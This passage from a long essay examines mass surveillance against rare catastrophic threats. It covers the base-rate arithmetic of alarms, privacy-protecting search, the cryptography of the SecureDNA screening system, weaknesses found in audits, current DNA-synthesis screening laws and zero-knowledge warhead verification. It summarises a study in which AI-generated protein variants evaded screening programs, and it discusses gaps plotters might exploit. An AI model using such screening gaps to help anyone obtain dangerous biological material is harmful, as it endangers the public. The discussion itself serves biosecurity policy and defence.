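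These cases give only limited support for using sensors to detect catastrophic weapons. The argument in *Caballes* applies to things nobody may possess, which might include a finished nuclear bomb but not glass, batteries or ordinary laboratory equipment. The dissenters, however, were willing to allow more when the danger is greater. In a footnote to his dissent, Souter reserved judgement about sniffs for explosives and for chemical or biological weapons, and wrote that what counts as reasonable depends partly on the demonstrated risk. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who also dissented, thought a dog sniffing for bombs would be "an entirely different matter". Whether a search that reveals only contraband infringes a moral right is a separate question from whether it is constitutional.

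### The arithmetic of rare threats

At a music festival, quite a few people are carrying drugs. The threats that worry Bostrom are far rarer, and rarity has a drastic effect on what an alarm is worth. The base rate is the share of real threats among everything that is checked. If b is the base rate, d the share of real threats that the sensor detects, and f the share of harmless people who set it off, then

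share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a government could check all 8 billion people for plans to commit mass murder, and one person in a million has such plans, which makes 8,000 plotters. Suppose its sensor detects 99 per cent of them and gives a false alarm for only 0.1 per cent of everybody else, which would make it far better than any of the dogs above. It would correctly flag 7,920 plotters but also about 8 million harmless people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

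For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. These figures are for a single check. If the system checked everyone every day and its errors fell on different people each time, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would put the average harmless person under suspicion about once every three years.

This arithmetic alone does not refute mass surveillance. If one officer could clear up a false alarm in a day, 8 million of them would take about 36,000 officers a year, which a world with many millions of police could manage if the stakes were high enough. Requiring a second test to raise an alarm too would cut the number of harmless people flagged from 8 million to 8,000, while still catching 7,841 plotters, if the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent. But errors are often not independent. Banknotes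 that fool one dog will probably fool the next, and if one program flags a vaccine researcher's purchases, another will too.

The plotters whom the system misses are a worse problem. By Bostrom's standard, preventive policing should make such acts "virtually impossible".

A sensor that detects 99 per cent of plotters misses, on average, 80 out of 8,000. If one success is enough for disaster, the sensor must catch every plotter to prevent it. Assuming each plotter tries once and detections are independent, the probability of catching all 8,000 is 0.99 to the power of 8,000, or about 10⁻³⁵. For a 50 per cent chance of catching everyone, the sensor could miss no more than about one plotter in 11,500.

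How much these misses matter depends on the weapon. If each plotter can destroy one city of a million people, 80 misses would kill 80 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. That would be horrifying, but far below the 1.2 billion deaths that Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilization. Without the sensor, 8,000 cities would be at risk. If each plotter can release a pathogen that kills billions, stopping 99 per cent of them achieves almost nothing.

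The figure of 10⁻³⁵ also depends heavily on the misses being independent. At the other extreme, the sensor would have a 99 per cent chance of catching every plotter and a 1 per cent chance of catching none, and the average number of misses would still be 80. Reality is presumably somewhere in between, since plotters will share the weaknesses they find or discover the same ones separately.

Checking several stages of a plot would help more. If a plotter has to get past three independent checks, each of which detects 99 per cent of plotters, and any one alarm is enough to start an investigation, only one plotter in a million will slip through. The chance of catching all 8,000 rises to about 99 per cent, but false alarms also rise, from 8 million to about 24 million. Requiring several alarms before investigating would put fewer harmless people under suspicion but let more plotters through.

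### Testing objects instead of intentions

The example assumed a sensor that detects plans, which doesn't exist. A system would have to look for outward signs of a plan, such as what someone reads, buys or writes, and harmless people show most of these signs too. If one person in a thousand reads about dangerous pathogens out of curiosity or for work, a system that flags such reading can't get its false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, however good its software.

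Sensors can detect objects more easily than intentions. Plutonium has physical properties that cat litter lacks, regardless of what the owner is thinking. An inspector can test a suspicious container again with a different instrument, as border officers do after a portal alarm, and often settle the matter without questioning anyone.

Testing objects also changes the base rate, because the system can ignore everyone who never handles them. Suppose a weapon requires a material that suppliers sell in a million orders a year, and each of the 8,000 plotters must place one of those orders. The base rate rises from one in a million to one in 125. The same sensor, with 99 per cent detection and 0.1 per cent false alarms, would flag 7,920 dangerous orders and 992 harmless ones, so almost nine alarms in ten would be real. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA rely on this advantage, though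 they also get false alarms.

The sensor reduces false alarms but still misses 80 plotters. If the weapon needs only common things, like the easy bomb in Bostrom's alternative history, nearly every household will contain the suspicious objects, and the government will again have to guess at intentions.

### Privacy for everyone but the target

When a search has to use information about people, differential privacy can guarantee that harmless people lose little by being in the data. It does this by adding random noise. An algorithm is differentially private if, for any two databases that differ only in one person's data, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. If ε is 0.1, for example, any result of the analysis that a person fears becomes at most about 10.5 per cent more likely because of her data.

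The same guarantee makes it impossible to find a plotter, because the search needs a result that depends on one person's data, which differential privacy forbids. With ε at 0.1, an algorithm that names Alice with a probability of 99 per cent when her data reveal a plot must also name her with a probability of at least 89 per cent when her data are innocent. Combining 99 per cent detection with 0.1 per cent false alarms would require an e^ε of at least 990, which would leave almost no privacy guarantee.

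In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016), Kearns, Roth and two other computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania proposed a way round this. They divide the population into targets, who get no privacy guarantee, and everyone else, whom they call protected. Their "protected differential privacy" requires only that the result should hardly change when a protected person's data change. The data are people's contacts, such as whom they phone or email. An investigator can find out whether someone is a target only by investigating that person, which takes resources.

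Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives an example of how arrests can indirectly expose private information. A patient with a rare, stigmatized disease has talked to an uncle who is a specialist and to a small-town doctor. If the police arrest both men for fraud connected with the disease, neighbours who see the list of arrests may wonder what links them and guess that the patient has the disease, even though nobody has published anything about the patient.

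The algorithm begins with a known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any further targets it finds, until it has uncovered a whole connected group of targets. This stage needs no noise because the targets' links to one another lead to the same group whoever their harmless friends are, and the published list contains only confirmed targets. To find a separate group, the algorithm ranks everyone not yet investigated by closeness to the known targets, for instance by shared contacts. Here a harmless go-between like the patient could affect the result, so the algorithm adds random noise to the scores before it decides whom to investigate next. If it finds k groups, the total privacy loss is (k − 1) × ε, however many people it investigates.

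Kearns and colleagues tested the method on a network of about 236,000 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, and on a larger network of scientific authors. Both networks were real, but the targets were simulated. With one dominant group of targets, the private search found almost as many as an ordinary search, and e^ε for the whole search levelled off at about 1.17. The private search lagged further behind when the targets formed several medium-sized groups. When all the groups were small, both searches did badly, and the private one found slightly fewer targets. e^ε stayed below 2 throughout, so no harm became twice as likely because of a protected person's contacts.

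These are good results for finding a terrorist network, but they don't apply to Bostrom's plotters, who need not know one another. In the experiments, each new group after the first added 1/20 to the privacy loss. With 8,000 lone plotters the total would be about 400, and a multiplier of e^400 would make the guarantee meaningless. Keeping the multiplier below 2 would require noise averaging more than 11,000 on a score that counts shared contacts, which would make the ranking practically random.

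The model also lets the agency see everyone's contacts, so it provides output privacy but no input privacy. Kearns and colleagues assume that investigations are secret and never wrong, but a search with a realistic error rate would put some harmless people on the list. They also treat whether someone is a target as a fixed fact separate from the private data. They leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible when the data themselves make someone a target, for example when the evidence of a plot is in a person's messages.

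Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee limits what outsiders can infer from the published list but not the intrusion of being investigated, and that their method can often increase one kind of privacy only by reducing the other. An agency could satisfy the guarantee perfectly, with ε at zero, by ignoring the network and investigating every person in the country. Kearns and colleagues reject that option because of its cost and because subjecting a whole population to background checks may be indefensible, though their definition of privacy allows it.

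## Secure computation and the screening of DNA orders

Secure computation can supply the input privacy that Kearns and colleagues' algorithm lacks. It works in principle for any calculation, but the computing resources it needs vary enormously by task. Few tasks need as little as finding the items that match a list without reading the other items.

Cryptographers call this task private set intersection. Two parties each have a list, and they learn which entries appear on both but nothing else about each other's list. For example, the police might have a list of stolen cars, and the owner of a car park might have a list of the cars inside. If no car appears on both lists, the police don't find out who parked there, and the owner doesn't find out which cars the police are looking for.

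### Phones and invoices

Garfinkel's example of the three bank robberies resembles a real case. In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men who had robbed a string of banks in Arizona and Colorado. It collected cell tower records covering more than 150,000 phone numbers and found a phone that had been near several of the banks. The method worked, but it also gave the FBI the whereabouts of many people who had nothing to do with the robberies.

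In 2014 Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum, computer scientists at Yale, published a protocol that could find such a phone while keeping the other numbers hidden. Several independent agencies, such as the police and a court, each hold their own key. The phone companies hand over their lists in encrypted form, and every agency adds its own layer of encryption to every entry. The order of the layers makes no difference, so a number that appears on three lists becomes the same unreadable string on all three. The agencies can see that a number repeats without knowing whose it is. They then decrypt only the matching entries. This requires every agency's key, so a court could refuse to continue if it thought there were suspiciously many matches.

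Estonia considered using secure computation on a much larger scale. In 2013 its parliament passed a law requiring companies to report their larger invoices, so that the tax board could find VAT fraud by comparing what buyers and sellers had declared. The president refused to sign it, partly because it would have given the state a detailed record of who traded with whom. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, then built a prototype for the tax board that split each invoice among several servers, so that no single server's owner could read it but the servers together could calculate which companies looked suspicious. The prototype worked on simulated data, but parliament passed a revised law in 2014, and the tax board has collected the invoices in readable form ever since. States have little reason to use the harder method when they can order companies to hand over their data.

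### Two secrets in one order

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies. The customer sends a sequence written in the four letters of the genetic code, and the company makes the molecule. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024), the price has fallen more than a thousandfold since 2002, and the number of people able to build a virus from such material has grown from dozens to many thousands. Biologists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but an attacker could use it to make a pathogen.

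Scientists recommended in 2006 that DNA synthesis companies check every order for dangerous sequences. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group, do so voluntarily, and Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that they account for about 80 per cent of the world's production. Conventional screening flags orders that resemble known pathogens, and experts then examine them. This is slow and becomes more expensive as orders multiply.

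Both the customer's sequence and the list of hazards may also need to be kept secret during screening. The sequence may be a valuable trade secret that the customer doesn't want to send to an outside screening service. Most dangerous viruses are already in public databases, but if the list included newly discovered threats, a plotter could learn from it which ones experts take seriously.

Baum and colleagues built SecureDNA to keep both secrets. Its designers include the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, who co-invented the RSA cipher. A Swiss foundation launched it in late 2022 and offers it for free.

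Cryptography can establish in secret whether two pieces of text are identical with little computation, but judging whether they are dangerously similar takes much more. The system's designers therefore simplify the task by doing the judging in advance. They build a list by cutting the genomes of known hazards into short stretches, adding variants that they predict would work in the same way, and removing stretches that also occur in harmless organisms. The program cuts each new order in the same way and only has to check whether any of its stretches is on the list.

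Like the sniffer dog, SecureDNA can detect only what someone has chosen beforehand. Drexler's AI could not be simplified in this way, because it is meant to detect unexpected plots.

### From plain hashes to a blinded key server

The company making the DNA, the provider, can screen an order by sending stretches of the ordered sequence to whoever keeps the list of hazardous sequences, but this lets the keeper of the list read the order.

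Hashing looks like an easy solution. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can calculate the text from the hash. The provider could hash the stretches of the order, the keeper could hash the list, and they could compare the hashes.

The sequences behind plain hashes can be guessed. Anybody can hash the stretches of every known gene and see which hashes match. A curious keeper could use this to find out what most customers ordered, and a curious provider could use it to find out what was on the list. Hashing every possible stretch would take more work, but a determined attacker with good hardware could do it for the shortest stretches, because there are few enough possibilities.

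A keyed hash mixes in a secret number, the key, so outsiders can no longer test their guesses. However, the provider and the keeper both need the key to produce hashes they can compare, so each can still test guesses against the other's hashes.

SecureDNA gives the key to a third party, the key server, which helps the provider compute the keyed hashes. To prevent the key server's owner from guessing what the hashes stand for, the provider first disguises them, which cryptographers call blinding. Let H be the hash of one stretch, written as a number, and k the secret key. The provider picks a random number r and sends H^r. The key server raises this to the power k and sends it back. The provider then undoes the effect of r:

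((H^r)^k)^(1/r) = H^k

The provider ends up with the keyed hash H^k without having seen k, and the owner of the key server has not seen H.

The calculation is hard to reverse because it uses remainders. For example, working modulo 23 means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23 at each step. Let H = 4, r = 3 and k = 7.

1. The provider calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18.
2. The key server calculates 18⁷, which leaves 6, and returns 6.
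3. The provider raises 6 to the power 4 and gets 1,296, which leaves 8.

Raising to the power 4 undoes raising to the power 3 because the two steps together raise a number to the power 12, and the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so the power 12 is the same as the power 1. Direct calculation confirms the result, since 4⁷ = 16,384 also leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23.

The owner of the key server cannot learn anything about the hash from the number 18, even by testing guesses with unlimited computing power. If the hash had been 2 and the random number 6, the provider would also have sent 18, because 2⁶ is 64 as well. Every other possible hash also gives 18 for some choice of r.

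The exponent k stays hidden from the provider for a different reason. The real system uses groups so large that nobody knows a practical way to find it. In this example, the numbers are small enough that anyone who sees 4 turn into 8 can find the exponent 7 by trying each possibility.

The database contains the keyed hashes of all the hazards, which the curators made using the same key server. The provider sends the number 8 to the database, and the database's software checks whether it is there. The database's owner doesn't have k, so they can't read the list or the order. If there is no match, the provider makes the DNA.

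The provider could still try to discover the list by submitting repeated guesses. But every guess has to go through the key server, which accepts only as many queries as a provider would plausibly need for real orders. This limit works like Drexler's query budget, except that it protects the list of threats from the companies that use it.

### Splitting the key

Anyone who runs the key server or steals its key, k, can misuse it to guess both the orders and the list. If the server broke down, every provider relying on it would have to stop work. To address these risks, SecureDNA splits the key with a method that Shamir published in 1979.

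Two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves its slope completely open. To share the key 7 among three servers, the designers could choose a random slope, say 3, and use the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11).

The key is the value at x = 0. The three servers get the values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5 (13 and 16 leave remainders of 2 and 5 when divided by 11). Any two of these values are enough to recover the key, 7. For example, the step from 10 to 2 is −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, and going back one step from 10 gives 7. A thief who has only the 10 learns nothing about the key, because each of the eleven possible keys has a line that passes through 10 at x = 1.

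The designers can require more shares by using a curve instead of a line. Baum and colleagues illustrate the system with five servers, any three of which are enough, so work can continue with two offline.

The servers never reconstruct the key, because that would put it back in one place. They apply their shares separately, and the provider combines the results. In the example, the key equals twice the first share minus the second (2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves 7 modulo 11). The shares are modulo 11 because the powers repeat every 11 steps modulo 23. The provider sends the blinded number 18 to both servers. The first raises it to the power 20 and the second to the power −2, and both happen to get 12. The provider multiplies the answers to get 144, which leaves 6 modulo 23, the same result the single key server returned. It then removes the blinding as before.

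The servers also replace their shares at regular intervals, for instance every two weeks. Old shares don't work with new ones, so a thief has to break into enough servers within the same period. This protects well against hackers, but it is less clear how well it protects anyone from SecureDNA itself, since SecureDNA operated all the key servers in the 2024 prototype. Splitting a key limits abuse by insiders only if the people holding the shares are independent.

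### What each party still learns

The provider reads the whole order because it has to make the DNA, so SecureDNA's cryptography hides the order only from the screening service. SecureDNA offers more privacy on benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, because no outsider reads the order.

The database's owner learns a little about each order. They can see how long it is, and may notice that two orders share a stretch, because identical stretches give identical keyed hashes. If an order matches a hazard, they can see which entries it matched. SecureDNA also records how many matches each provider's certificate has produced, so that its staff can spot someone who seems to be probing the database.

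All this assumes that the provider wants to avoid making anything dangerous. Baum and colleagues say that no software can stop a provider from skipping the check unless the manufacturer has built the check into the machine. An honest provider gets a signed and dated receipt showing how many stretches of DNA it screened and against which version of the list. It could use this in court to show that it had followed good practice. The receipt doesn't prove that the provider made only the DNA it had screened.

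SecureDNA has exemption tokens for laboratories with good reasons to order dangerous DNA, such as developing a vaccine against bird flu. A researcher asks her institution's biosafety officer for permission to order certain sequences. If the officer signs a digital certificate and the researcher proves her identity with a physical security key, the system lets those sequences through. The system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers each time someone orders an exempted hazard. The biosafety officer's authority comes from a chain of certificates that starts with the SecureDNA Foundation and passes through a national body.

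This is a fairly ordinary form of flow governance. A mathematical procedure checks whether a sequence is on the list, and a human official who knows the laboratory decides whether the customer should have it. A corrupt or careless official could still approve the wrong person.

### The test on real orders

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on anonymized orders that providers in the United States, Europe and China had already filled. The orders contained more than 150,000 sequences, totaling 67 million base pairs. About 6 million of those base pairs were for storing computer data in DNA, and the rest were for biological research.

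About 96 per cent of the sequences matched nothing. About 2.6 per cent matched only entries that the curators had already marked for removal because they also occur in harmless organisms, so these sequences would not have caused an alert in normal use. The curators' work cut the share of sequences with a match from about 4 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

The paper divides that last 1.3 per cent by type of match and by outcome. Of all sequences, 0.45 per cent contained only standard laboratory material that originally came from a regulated organism or a human virus, and 0.86 per cent contained something from a potential hazard. SecureDNA allowed 0.91 per cent with an alert and denied 0.41 per cent. It denied 47 per cent of the potential hazards, which is about 0.4 per cent of all sequences, and allowed the rest with an alert, along with the standard material.

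| Share of all sequences | Result |
|---|---|
| about 98.7% | no alert |
| 0.91% | alert, but allowed |
| 0.41% | denied |

Baum and colleagues then checked every alert and denial by hand and found no random false alarms, meaning matches with unrelated DNA that happened to contain the same stretch. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it had matched. None of the data storage orders matched a hazard. They were a particularly good test because their sequences encode computer files, so any match would have been a coincidence.

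This is an impressive result, but it covers only false alarms about the DNA, not about the customer. Almost all the customers were presumably legitimate scientists. If so, nearly every denial would have kept dangerous DNA from a harmless person. Because plotters are so rare, most of the people stopped by even a perfect DNA test will have good intentions. The exemption tokens are meant to deal with this.

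The burden would still be small. Baum and colleagues estimate that screening would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide, and many of the denied sequences seemed to come from single customers who had ordered numerous versions of one gene. An excellent sensor for murderous plans, by comparison, would wrongly flag 8 million people. A biosafety officer can settle most of the refusals by checking what a laboratory has permission to work on, without anyone searching a house or reading a scientist's messages.

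The test provides much less evidence about how often the system misses dangerous orders, because nobody knows whether any of the 150,000 sequences came from someone planning an attack, and the orders were not designed to fool the system. The team also ran separate checks with sequences from every species on the US, EU and Australia Group control lists (the Australia Group is an association of countries that coordinates export controls), but it reports these only briefly. In earlier work, which SecureDNA summarises on its website, the researchers tested their method of predicting variants on a virus that infects only bacteria.

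Secure computation is fast and cheap enough for screening DNA orders, despite its reputation for being impractically slow. Screening an order of typical length takes less time than loading most web pages. The prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year and could screen 10 billion base pairs in that time. Baum and colleagues calculate that $50,000 worth of hardware would be enough to screen all the DNA made in the world for the next five years, and that a very large provider would need only three ordinary desktop computers of its own. A $50 Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, would be enough for a benchtop machine.

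### What independent researchers found

Good cryptography can fail because of how programmers use it. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, which Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues presented at a security conference in San Diego in February 2026, is the first thorough outside examination of SecureDNA's engineering. The published descriptions of the system were not detailed enough, so the researchers had to work out part of its design from the source code. They then modelled the exchanges between the computers and used a program to look for logical flaws.

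Sherman and colleagues' main finding was that SecureDNA's authentication worked in one direction only, though they did not break the cryptography. A provider could check that the key servers and the database were genuine, but these could not reliably verify who was connecting. If a provider had connected to a corrupted server, an attacker could have exploited this flaw to get round the query limits that protect the secrecy of the hazard list. Sherman and colleagues reported the problem to the SecureDNA team and proposed a better protocol, which the team adopted in version 1.1.0 of the software.

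They also found that the database's answers were not tied firmly enough to the questions. The software did not allow the kind of reconnection that would have made this a problem, but they thought it unwise to leave the weakness in place for a future version.

Customers' orders were the best protected part of the system. Even if the standard encryption between the computers had failed completely, the blinding would have kept the orders secret. The SecureDNA team seemed to Sherman and colleagues to care most about customers' privacy, because it wants companies to adopt the system. The team thought keeping the hazard list secret mattered less, since most known hazards are public. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, and pointed out that a much simpler design would have been enough if the list didn't need hiding.

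The SecureDNA team also told Sherman and colleagues that the system's security relies heavily on monitoring. Software raises an alert when someone behaves oddly, and staff can step in. Sherman and colleagues had not seen this part of the code, and SecureDNA's published description of the system does not mention it. The monitoring may well work, but outsiders have to trust the team about it, and a verifiable system was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

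Baum and colleagues split the key so that no single server can compromise customers' privacy, but the system still depends on one organization. Sherman and colleagues describe the SecureDNA Foundation as the "singular root of trust". It generates the key, issues the certificates on which all the others depend, and releases the software and its updates. Baum and colleagues plan a version in which the key never exists on any one machine, even at the beginning, which would remove the first of these powers. The foundation would still write the software that everyone runs, though most of the code is public and anyone can inspect it.

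### What screening cannot reach

SecureDNA checks only the orders that providers submit to it, so it misses orders to companies that don't screen and DNA made on privately owned synthesizers without a built-in check. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, 王 (2026) cites Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who says people can also modify DNA without ordering it. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help against natural pandemics too.

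Eighty per cent coverage sounds high, but it would stop four plotters in five only if they chose their suppliers at random. Someone who has thought about it will look for a supplier in the other fifth. The estimate also refers to the amount of DNA and not to the number of companies, many of which are small. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) still treats it as a goal for 2030 that more than 80 per cent of companies should screen both their orders and their customers. Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, also wants nine providers in ten to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and wants enough secrecy that a plotter can't easily tell which providers might let an order through. (That secrecy would also make it harder for the public to tell which providers are careless.)

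A screening program that compares orders with known hazards relies on dangerous proteins having familiar sequences. In October 2025, researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could undermine this assumption. They took 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, and used AI to generate more than 70,000 altered versions that it predicted might keep their function. They then tested four screening programs, not including SecureDNA, on these sequences. The programs recognised the original proteins well but missed many of the altered versions, and one missed more than three-quarters of them.

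The Microsoft team told the programs' developers before publishing, and most of the developers improved their software. Afterwards, the programs detected on average about 97 per cent of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been dangerous, and designing a toxin is much easier than designing a virus that spreads. Still, 3 per cent is a lot to miss if an attacker can try many designs, and the AI tools have kept improving.

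The team's publication was itself an example of structured transparency. The researchers left the most sensitive data out of the article and gave them to an independent biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which decides who may see them and for what purpose.

Baum and colleagues expect the same trend to weaken SecureDNA. Its list can include predicted variants, but any list will be less complete as more new designs become possible for the same purpose. They think screening may keep pandemic viruses out of most people's reach for many years but will eventually fail against proteins designed from scratch. One response is to control the design tools and log what they produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a related approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which is a proof of concept for marking AI-generated proteins with a hidden watermark. A watermark could help a provider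 recognise these proteins, but only if the tool that designed them adds one.

Under another proposal, providers would keep the keyed hashes of all past orders, and trusted parties would each hold part of the old keys. After a catastrophe, the key holders could combine their parts and search the records for the pathogen's DNA, which might identify whoever ordered it. The risk of being identified could deter some plotters, though not those willing to die. But the archive would also leave records of harmless orders that a later government could try to search, whereas almost nothing would remain if nobody kept the hashes. Customers would depend on the key holders to refuse every request that falls short of a catastrophe.

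### The law in late 2026

No country seems to have a law in force that requires every DNA provider to screen its orders. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported this, and the new American policy of November 2026 has not changed it. The post mentions a requirement in California, but that requirement applies only to the California State University system.

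The United States has come closest, by attaching conditions to research money. A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from providers who declared that they screened orders. An executive order in May 2025 paused the framework and required officials to revise or replace it. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, summarises the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

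Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must check who their customers are and screen orders with a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of approved suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

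Under the policy, new benchtop machines will also have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gronvall worries about the many machines that laboratories already own. 王 reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but doesn't require them to.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not bind laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding. Suppliers may screen everyone, since a single procedure is simpler. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and NTI notes that responsible firms have had to compete with others that don't screen. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford,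 nevertheless called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could go further, but neither had become law by November 2026. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a proposal by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar to require every provider selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests. The industry isn't the main obstacle, since leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

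Europe is also still at the proposal stage. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which would introduce screening and reporting duties that also cover benchtop machines, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains. The Commission's text, which the Council of the EU has published, cites "divergent or absent national rules" as a problem. Health ministers first debated the proposal in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Britain has official guidance for providers and customers, and its ministers were considering a law in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

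Closing much of the gap may not require a worldwide treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if the United States required everyone selling there to screen orders, many foreign providers would do so for commercial reasons. That seems plausible for large exporters, but the requirement would do little about a foreign provider that sells only in its own country.

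None of these rules depends on cryptography like SecureDNA's, and the American policy fits rather awkwardly with it. Verified screeners will have to report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A screener that can't read the orders could report little more than which provider sent the flagged order and which hazard it matched, so the FBI would have to get the rest from the provider. Suppliers must also keep their screening and customer records for at least eight years. If these records include the sequences, a customer's harmless orders will be hidden from the screening service but available to any official who can compel the supplier to hand them over.

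## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

A government or company sometimes wants to show that it is obeying a rule, but the evidence is secret. A country that agrees to destroy nuclear warheads can't let foreign inspectors look inside them, and an AI company doesn't want its rivals to see how its model works. In principle, both could satisfy inspectors with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

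### Marbles and buckets

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. In a simplified version, she prepares two pairs of buckets while he isn't looking. She puts the same random number of marbles, say 700, into both buckets of one pair, and another random number into both buckets of the other. Bob picks a pair and counts the marbles to check that its two buckets match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts those. If he finds 742 marbles in each, he has good reason to think that the bags matched, but he can't tell whether each held 42 marbles or 142.

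Suppose the bags hold 42 and 45. Alice can hide the difference only by rigging a pair of buckets, with 703 marbles in one and 700 in the other. Bob has an even chance of catching her if she rigs one pair and is certain to catch her if she rigs both, so her chance of fooling him is at most one half. If they repeat the procedure 20 times with fresh buckets, her chance of fooling him every time is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. In Glaser and colleagues' version, Bob checks nine of ten pairs, so six rounds would be equally convincing.

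When Alice uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince Bob of a claim, the proof must have three properties. Completeness means that if the claim is true and Alice follows the rules, Bob will accept it. Soundness means that if the claim is false, Bob will almost certainly reject it, however Alice tries to cheat. Zero knowledge means that Bob learns only that the claim is true.

The usual test for zero knowledge is whether Bob could have produced everything he saw without Alice's help. The marble example meets this test only approximately. Because Alice added a random number, Bob learns almost nothing from the number 742 except that neither bag held more than 742 marbles. She can make this leak as small as she likes by choosing the random number from a larger range.

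### The warhead protocol

Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia have focused on missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. A treaty that required countries to destroy warheads would need a way to detect fakes, because a country could hand over dummies and hide the real weapons. Inspectors could expose a dummy by X-raying it, but an X-ray of a real warhead would reveal its design.

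The traditional answer is an information barrier, an electronic device that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The country that owns the warhead may suspect that the device secretly stores the measurements, while the inspector may suspect that the country has rigged the light. Neither can easily check a chip with millions of microscopic parts.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid taking the sensitive measurement at all. They published the best-known version of their method in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It uses bubble detectors, tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. When a fast neutron interacts with a droplet, the droplet turns into a bubble that stays in place, so the tube keeps a running count without electronics.

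An earlier paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, sets out the steps:

1. The inspector chooses a warhead at random from a site where the host has deployed its weapons. This is the reference warhead. The two sides seal it in a container, and do the same with the item that the host wants to destroy.
2. They agree on a total, called N(max), which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
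3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions she wants to use.
4. The host knows its own design, so it can work out how many bubbles the warhead will let through at each position. In private, it exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, so that this preload and the expected count add up to N(max). It prepares two detectors for every position and covers them so that the inspector can't see the bubbles.
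5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the other item.
6. They send neutrons through both objects and count the bubbles. If the objects are the same, every detector contains about N(max) bubbles.

The preloads are like a photographic negative of the warhead. When the measurement adds the positive image, the result is a uniform grey.

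*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) presents simulations in which N(max) is 5,000. Suppose the host expects 3,200 bubbles at one position. It preloads the detector with 1,800, and the inspector counts about 5,000. At another position, behind thicker metal, the host may expect only 900 bubbles, so it preloads 4,100 and she again counts about 5,000. Neutrons arrive at random, so a typical count will differ from 5,000 by about 71, the square root of 5,000. The inspector knew the expected count and its typical variation before she started, so a successful test teaches her nothing about the design.

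The random variation in the bubble counts must not reveal anything either. If the host could preload exactly 1,800 bubbles, only the other 3,200 would vary, typically by about 57. An inspector who saw the results of many tests could calculate the 3,200 from the size of that variation. The host prevents this by letting the preload vary at random too, by about 42. Independent variations combine by adding their squares, and 57² + 42² is about 71², so the total varies by the same amount wherever the detector is placed.

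### Why the inspector chooses

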